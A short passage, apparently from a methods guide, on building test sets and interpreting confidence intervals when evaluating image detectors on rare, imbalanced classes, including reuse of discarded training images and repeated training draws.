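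If a dataset was made imbalanced by discarding training images, those images can serve as extra test images. Cutting a class from 500 training images to 5 frees 495, which makes 595 with the 100 official test images. A naturally imbalanced dataset has no discarded images, so its rarest classes need new photographs, preferably of different animals or patients. Averaging over a group of rare classes requires fewer images per class, but it can hide a class that the detector always rejects.

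These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test images. Training on a different set of five images could change a class's rate by more than the width of the interval, so each version also needs several random draws of the training images.
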